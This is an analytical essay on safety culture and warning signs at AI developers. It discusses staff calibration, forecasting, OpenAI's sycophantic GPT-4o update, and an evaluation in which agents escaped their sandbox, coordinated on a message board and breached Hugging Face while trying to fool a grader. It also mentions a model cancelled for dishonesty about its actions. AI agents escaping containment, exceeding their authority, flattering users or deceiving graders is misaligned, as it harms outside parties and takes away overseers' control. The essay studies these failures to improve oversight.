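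Unfamiliarity with safety arguments would be an important source of unfounded confidence, because a researcher who has never met the argument that a model might resist shutdown has no reason to test for it. But the evidence that unfamiliarity causes this confidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explains only about 5% of the variation in whether people think catastrophic risks are overstated. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field randomly assigned survey participants to read a short passage, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and the warnings made no statistically significant difference to their views. One short passage can teach only a little, though, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

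Field's results are also not evidence that safety staff at AI developers share this ignorance. Most of the academics in his sample do not write safety claims. The people who do would recognise all of his terms, so their confidence needs a different test.

### The survey that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a survey in which staff at AI developers estimate how likely particular safeguards are to fail and someone then checks the estimates against what happened. Developers do collect staff judgements for other purposes, including as evidence in Anthropic's risk reports. Without a record of how accurate such estimates are, nobody can say whether most of these staff are overconfident about their own safeguards.

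Running such a survey would not be hard. Before each release, a company could ask its staff for private, anonymous probabilities on questions with clear answers, such as whether outside testers will get past a certain filter within 30 days. Suppose staff are 90% sure of each of 20 predictions, and 14 come true. If they were well calibrated and the predictions were independent, they would get 14 or fewer right only about once in 90 times. Such a record could show whether the people who make claims about catastrophe tend to be too sure about smaller claims, though it could not directly test the claims about catastrophe.

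The results would be most useful if they separated the answers of the team that built the safeguard from those of colleagues who know it well but have less stake in it. A company could do this internally before deciding whether to publish anything.

### What staff have said in public

Without surveys, the best evidence of what staff think comes from those who have spoken out. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. According to Nolan, there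 were more than 1,300 by September.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter can't just reflect junior staff disagreeing with confident leaders. Amodei is also one of the two people who decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate, which shows how little can be inferred from general concern about someone's view of specific claims. Signing did not commit anyone to the view that a current model was unsafe. The number of signatures also doesn't establish what proportion of staff agreed, because some who agreed may not have signed, and colleagues or bosses may have influenced others.

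Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Nolan reports that, in Coxon's view, staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understand the danger. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about his colleagues. He also worked on the pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), and not on testing safeguards.

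Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed part of his account while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he also judges current models to be low-risk. These views are compatible if nearly all the danger comes from more capable models that nobody has built yet. His willingness to say alarming things in public makes his reassurances more likely to be sincere. But his fear of future models is not evidence that current models are low-risk, which is the only one of these views that resembles a safety claim.

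Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one insider's impression, but if it is accurate, AI developers differ from NASA before Challenger, where managers gave far lower estimates of risk than working engineers. The comparison is limited because NASA's managers were estimating the risk of the shuttle they were about to launch, while Marks was describing concern about where the technology is heading.

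Concern extends beyond Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safety team in February 2026, described something closer to production pressure, saying that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). These statements show that not everyone at the companies is complacent, but people who speak publicly are probably not typical of those who don't.

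### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even a candid survey would measure only what people believe about their work, and people can be wrong about things they experience every day. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on.

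The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the low end is far from what the programmers believed.

Experience did not correct them, probably because a programmer sees how long a job took with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. Similarly, a safety team sees how a safeguard performed but usually not how a worse one would have performed on the same test.

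The slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and it could not reliably time programmers who ran several AI agents at once.

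METR concluded that newer AI tools probably do speed programmers up, but that its trial could no longer measure by how much. It still regards programmers' own estimates as unreliable. The finding that experienced programmers misjudged AI's effect in 2025 still stands, but the new results don't show whether programmers still overestimate it.

The programmers had some idea of where AI would help most, even if they were poor at judging how much. TFD (2026) reanalysed the later data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Safety staff might likewise know which of their safeguards is weakest without knowing how often it fails. If so, a company would do better to ask them where to test than to accept their estimates instead of testing.

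### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas METR's programmers overestimated how much AI was helping them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with results. He concluded that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

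Todd himself expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

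An event arriving early does not by itself prove that a forecast was bad, because half of all events should arrive before the median dates a well-calibrated forecaster gives. The misses are also not independent. Todd thinks that many forecasters, including himself, doubted that a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that this one error would make many predictions too slow at once. He also scored forecasts on questions where progress was easy to measure, but most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

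Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a more favourable picture of forecasts made for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks, on programming and computer use, were fairly close. The forecasts clearly failed on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking skill affects both how much harm a model could do and how secure its test environment needs to be.

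Some insiders have noticed the pattern in themselves. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July letter, wrote that AI's progress had surprised her "again and again", even though she kept updating her predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster would also be surprised often, but about as often by slow progress as by fast progress.

### Why speed matters for safety margins

A developer that tests its models at intervals is also implicitly forecasting that they will not outgrow their safeguards before the next test. Suppose a safeguard is adequate up to a certain level of ability, and the current model is at 40% of that level. If ability doubles every six months, a model tested six months later will be at 80%. If it doubles every four months, that model will be at about 113%, having passed the limit roughly three weeks before the test.

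Todd says he had not fully appreciated that, early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A team that sees a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability rise from 2% to 4% may expect 6% next time and get 8%, then 16%. Its safety claim could be well supported when written and unfounded by the next review, even if the safeguard has not changed.

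Testing more often and setting the limit further below the point of danger would both help. Both take time and money, and a team that sincerely expects slow progress will see less reason to do either. The team could base the testing interval on the fastest progress it has recently seen rather than the progress it expects. In the example above, testing every three months would have shown the model at about 67% of the limit, with time left to strengthen the safeguard.

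## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test scores against testers' unease

Frequent testing does not catch a fault that no test covers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. It can do more harm than encouraging a bad business idea. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

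OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the much fuller one on 2 May.

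### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes, including one that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen even if no single change looks alarming, since four changes that each cut the main signal's influence by a tenth would together cut it by about a third.

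### What each check showed

| Check before release | Result | Could it have revealed flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No, because none of them tracked it |
| Safety evaluations: mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions | Hardly, because most flattered users are not malicious |
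| A/B tests: a small group of users tries the new version | Users liked it | No, because people often like flattery |
| Expert testers, who talk to the model at length | Some felt that it was slightly off | Yes, though only informally |

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B tests were also more likely to come back to this version every day.

OpenAI calls the expert testing a "vibe check". Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner told the Times that the team had said the version felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to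 discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The employees were speaking months later, and hindsight may have made them remember the warning as clearer than it was. OpenAI wrote within a week of the release, but it had an interest in making the warning sound vague.

The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well.

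### The error in the decision

The good offline scores were almost no evidence about flattery, because a sycophantic model would have scored about as well as an honest one (in the terms used earlier, their likelihood ratio was close to 1). The A/B results were more misleading, since flattery may have been one of the reasons users liked the update. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings both as a training reward and as a measure in its A/B tests, so a good result on that measure partly confirmed that the model had learned to please people, but did not show whether it pleased them too much.

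A later experiment with 2,405 participants supports this reading. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published it in *Science* in March 2026, and Lee (2026) describes it in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again, so a developer that chooses between versions by how often users return will tend to choose the flattering one.

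The testers' unease was therefore the only evidence about the problem, and OpenAI gave more weight to results that did not measure it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks". The testers were the only source of warning because of an earlier mistake. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models already discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Like the fire hazard in the Nimrod's safety case, the risk was known, but nobody had properly assessed it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

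OpenAI probably believed sincerely that the update was fit for release. It expected the change to be subtle and planned no special announcement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised the new personality, which would have been unlikely if the company had expected ridicule. But the evidence OpenAI preferred also suited its business. By then, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success, and Nick Turley, the product head who had championed such measures, was overseeing the update. Motivated reasoning is therefore possible, although neither account proves it.

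After the rollback, OpenAI reassured users again, telling them that they now had a version with "more balanced" behaviour, but neither of its accounts gives a sycophancy score for that version. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was in use for only about four days, so it cannot explain crises that arose throughout that spring and summer.

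### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account, OpenAI announced these changes:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch, and treat problems such as deception, hallucination (stating invented facts), unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking it.
- It would block launches on the strength of rough measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good.
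- It would give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules on behaviour.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

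### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI published results within months of promising to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 (lower is better) on a fixed set of realistic conversations, against 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model that replaced it in August. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

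OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the graders in training and testing looked for similar things, the model may partly have learned to avoid the sycophancy that graders recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, grants that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short run but warns that people may stop noticing it. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations.

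In May 2025, OpenAI had studied emotional reliance but not included it in its release checks. That October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* listed emotional reliance among its new evaluation sets. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the new default models ChatGPT received in August 2026, also covers emotional reliance. It has no section on sycophancy, however, so readers cannot compare the new models with GPT-5 on the fault that prompted the promises. OpenAI may still have tested for sycophancy internally.

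The August card also records a conflict similar to the one in April 2025. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 3.3% of the previous default model's replies broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 9.9% for its main replacement. An experiment with real users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. This time it had measured the relevant behaviour in both settings and published the unfavourable result. The new model also did better than the versions in use before June.

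How reassuring the experiment with users was depends on its size, because such failures are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that about 0.02% of an earlier version's replies would break the company's mental health rules. An experiment would need to check roughly 400,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%. ChatGPT has enough traffic for that, but a much smaller experiment would probably have missed such a rise.

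There is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deception was on the May 2025 list of problems that could block a launch. But the rule leaves room for judgement. In July OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 despite finding that it was more inclined than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended, because such cases were still rare.

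OpenAI's harder promise was to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the numbers look good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not clearly show whether it kept that promise, since a model that has "regressed" may have scored worse. A closer case is the sexually explicit version of ChatGPT that OpenAI shelved indefinitely in March 2026. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises a Financial Times report, the company wanted long-term research because it lacked hard data on the effects. Employees and investors had both worried about minors and emotional dependence, but a company may listen to investors for other reasons.

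Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, two months after the less flattering GPT-5 came out, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The industry has not solved the problem of sycophancy either. Cheng and her colleagues tested 11 models from several developers on about 2,000 stories in which most Reddit commenters thought the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, Lee reports. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison quotes.

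### When should unease stop a release?

OpenAI's decision to release the update has a reasonable defence. Testers who look for faults will nearly always find something, and a company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. The testers' judgement is also partly a matter of taste, and users may reasonably disagree with it. OpenAI could undo the update within a day, unlike NASA's managers, who could not recall a shuttle after launch.

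How much a complaint should count depends on how often testers complain about sound updates. Suppose that 10 updates in 100 have a serious fault and that testers object to 8 of those 10. If they also object to half of the 90 sound updates, they raise 53 complaints, and only 15% of these are about faulty updates. If they object to just 9 of the sound ones, 47% of their complaints are about faulty updates. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to sound updates, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. A company could measure this by logging every complaint before launch and later checking how each update turned out, including the ones that went well.

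A fair rule would require the company to check whether any of its tests would have come out worse if a tester's complaint were right before counting good scores against that complaint. If none would, the company should hold the release and test the complaint directly, but only for a fixed period, say a week, so that testers don't have a permanent veto. Testers would supply examples of what bothers them, and other people would compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which. With 200 prompts, a rise in excessive praise from 40% of answers to 60% would be far too large to put down to chance.

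Human judges matter here because *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that researchers mostly measure sycophancy without asking people how they perceive it. Automated tests can also mislead, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) showed that small details in a benchmark's templates, such as where the formatting instructions appear, can decide which model looks more sycophantic. The comparison should test the product that people will use, since *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found different rates of sycophancy in chat interfaces and in the programming interfaces that researchers often use for tests.

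If the result is still unclear after a week, the decision should depend on how bad the possible harm is and how quickly the company would notice it. Being able to roll back an update protects less against flattery than against most faults, because many affected users will enjoy being flattered. The person who decides should not also be responsible for user growth. OpenAI promised to act on qualitative signals but did not specify how strong a signal must be or who judges it, so managers under pressure could still set a complaint aside without technically breaking the promise.

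## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach: warnings seen and set aside in 2026

The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update had little evidence to support their unease, but in the summer of 2026 other OpenAI staff had firmer warnings. They had seen AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) do things that their test environment was supposed to prevent. OpenAI continued testing, and in July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

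The tests measured hacking ability. Each of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym requires an agent to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

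### What staff saw and what they did

Nearly everything known about the staff's decisions comes from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August: a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. OpenAI reports that around that time "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, what the team concluded or whom it told.

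On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and move around the network, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the staff were not alarmed by hacking because the run was a hacking test.

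The agents kept the service so busy that it crashed late on 4 July. While investigating the outage the next day, responders found that intruders had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

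Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimate that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copy some private data.

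According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July. Its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced the connection on 21 July. By then, about eight weeks had passed since the team's sighting in May, and 24 days since the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

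The enquiry of 17 July is good evidence that the people who made it were sincere. If they had suspected their own agents, they would probably have checked their own logs first. The enquiry doesn't show what the May team or the June responders believed.

### The beliefs behind the restart

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that it ran its benchmarks in "a highly isolated environment", and it later said that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. A sandbox test is only as thorough as the escape attempts it includes, and Wijk and colleagues report that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out, a validation exercise with 100 agents would find nothing 99% of the time. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would get out is about 86%. The real agents could also share what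 they found, so one success could help hundreds of others.

The earlier validation was also out of date by the end of May, because agents had been seen on the internet. After the July outage, OpenAI needed to know how many more flaws its agents could find, which it could not learn by closing the known ones. The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses did not show that other attempts would fail.

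OpenAI also seems to have treated the outage as a security problem and not as a sign of misalignment. It does not describe the leaders' reasoning, but they opened a security incident and responded as they would to a human intruder, by removing it and fixing the security holes. The intruder was the model being tested, however, and it would return with the next run. Rebuilding the service could not change what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that probing of computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded the probing.

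An alignment investigation in early July might have examined why the agents were looking for a way out. OpenAI eventually traced much of the cause to the test itself. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task honestly had looked for ways to cheat. Removing the unsolved tasks before the restart would have left far fewer agents with a reason to escape, though it would not have fixed the sandbox.

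OpenAI had a sensible reason for switching off some of the safeguards it uses for released models, since a model that refuses to hack gets a misleadingly low score on a hacking test. But a monitor that only reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts) and alerts staff need not lower the score. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach.

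OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the incident is an easy test because OpenAI used lessons from the breach to improve its monitors' detection of such behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff received an alert, understood what the agents were doing, and let the run continue.

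### Where the information stopped

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Two separate groups already knew about the board, but the information had not reached those leaders. The May team had seen it about six weeks earlier, and the June responders had identified it a week before the outage, in the same kind of evaluation and on the same kind of service.

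Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" fits this well, because nobody needed to hide anything. Once the on-call staff had decided that the run could continue, the alert may have seemed resolved. The May team may have reported what it saw to people who worked on training and had no part in security incidents. These are guesses, but OpenAI's planned changes are consistent with them. The company wants clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run, and it concedes that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

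The outage was the third sign in six weeks, after the sighting in May and the alert in June, that agents were getting around their restrictions. Some of the earlier activity had happened during training, which suggested a habit in the models and not just a fault in one evaluation. Anyone missing this information could have attributed the outage to one serious flaw in one piece of software.

OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how much staff should have done. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day says "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI admitted a mistake and not only a missed opportunity.

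### What outsiders were able to check

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, though in practice almost all of the behaviour examined dated from 7 July onwards. It excluded the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned remedies.

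| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff do after the sighting in May? | Not explained | Outside the scope |
| Why did staff let the June run continue? | No reason given | Not examined |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to the test, and later to satisfy its grader | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Did OpenAI's monitoring and response work? | Weaknesses admitted | Outside the scope |

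The third row shows how the outside investigators improved the account. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and that "all evidence" suggested a narrow focus on solving ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board, well before the attack. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, and the attack grew out of their attempts to fool it. OpenAI's August summary also describes this mistaken belief but still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. The July explanation was a natural one, but OpenAI gave it after a few days' work, and reconstructing the incident took more than a month.

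The investigators disclosed several limits on their work. They relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. These limits don't undermine their main findings about the agents, but they mean that nobody outside OpenAI has independently checked the published account of what its staff knew.

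Pressure for more disclosure had begun in July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident two days after the company revealed its role, saying the investigation was still under way. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August report largely met that request on the technical side, with a timeline accurate to the minute, but it devotes only a few sentences to the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. The day after it appeared, Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, pointed out that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity. They considered the limits of the outside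 investigation more frightening than its findings.

### Drift or surprise?

Barkett and colleagues cite the breach as an example of false assurance from past success. The sequence looks like the one before the Challenger disaster. Staff saw a warning sign, nothing terrible followed, work continued, and the next sign was worse.

But normalization of deviance happens within a group that repeatedly accepts the same warning sign, and there is no evidence of such a group here. The sequence took about six weeks, compared with years at NASA, and different people seem to have seen different parts of it. The July leaders had never heard of the message board, so they could not have grown used to it. OpenAI's documents also don't mention a deadline that might have hurried them. The research model had no launch date, although a company racing to build better models may put pressure on its staff in less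 visible ways.

Staff may instead have become used to cheating in general. OpenAI calls it a common problem in training and says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen. Engineers who patch cheats routinely could easily have treated an agent's note to another agent as one more to patch. The repairs of 5 and 6 July fit this explanation, but only the engineers' messages from those days could confirm it.

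OpenAI's preferred explanation is that the event was new. It describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking systems without authorisation. Observers quoted by Booth call it the first real case of losing control of an AI, which researchers had feared for years. Surprise is a good explanation for May, when an agent asking for a missing file must have looked more odd than dangerous, but a weaker one for late June, when responders knew that agents were communicating and moving around the network. By 7 July the company as a whole had enough information to expect another escape, even if no single decision-maker did.

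All these signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI's timeline includes the events that led to the breach but not the alerts and oddities that came to nothing. If staff had investigated hundreds of similar alerts that spring and all had been harmless, the advice of 27 June would be easier to understand, but OpenAI has not published how many there were.

Part of the criticism still holds despite this objection, because it does not depend on predicting anything. The sandbox was supposed to keep agents apart and off the internet. The May team had seen it fail at both, and the June responders had seen agents communicating. Staff could reasonably have doubted that the agents would attack another company, but the claim that the agents were contained was already false. Pausing a single evaluation would also have caused little disruption, far less than delaying a shuttle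 launch.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a run. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff who are paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers, and eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems.

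In June, the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops it unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. Thiokol's engineers lost the equivalent protection the night before the Challenger launch.

How much the rule disrupts work depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose that monitors send 100 severe alerts a month, of which 2 are real, and that staff can clear 90% of the false ones in time. They would pause about 12 runs a month, 1 in 6 of them for a real problem. That seems tolerable. If they could clear only half of the false alarms, they would pause 51 runs, and people whose work kept stopping would press them to decide faster. OpenAI's August documents don't include a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how strong that pressure will be.

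The rule's effect also depends on what staff count as a false positive. The alert of 27 June was accurate, and responders correctly explained its cause. The rule would have stopped the run if "false positive" means only an alert about activity that did not happen. If the term can also cover an alert that staff have explained and are not worried about, the run would have continued, as it did.

OpenAI shut down the compromised service in early July, but this was not enough, because it restarted the evaluations within two days without finding out why the agents had behaved as they did. The promise to clarify who can approve a restart may therefore matter more than the 30-minute limit. OpenAI has not said what evidence that person will need. A useful standard would require an explanation of the model's behaviour as well as a software repair, and approval from someone who has seen all earlier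 reports about that model.

After the breach, OpenAI acted more cautiously than it had in early July. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. But agents escaped a sandbox again in September, after the post-July upgrades, and OpenAI paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

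A Chinese account of a former employee's essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that in an incident after the July breach, monitoring raised an alarm but did not shut the model down. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If the alarm was in the most severe category, OpenAI's targets allowed about an hour: 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 more to clear the alert. The response was still far better than in June, when an alert did not stop the run at all.

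### Robinson's case against trial and error

The former employee was David Robinson, who published the essay in The Atlantic in early October 2026 after resigning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years at the company, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases.

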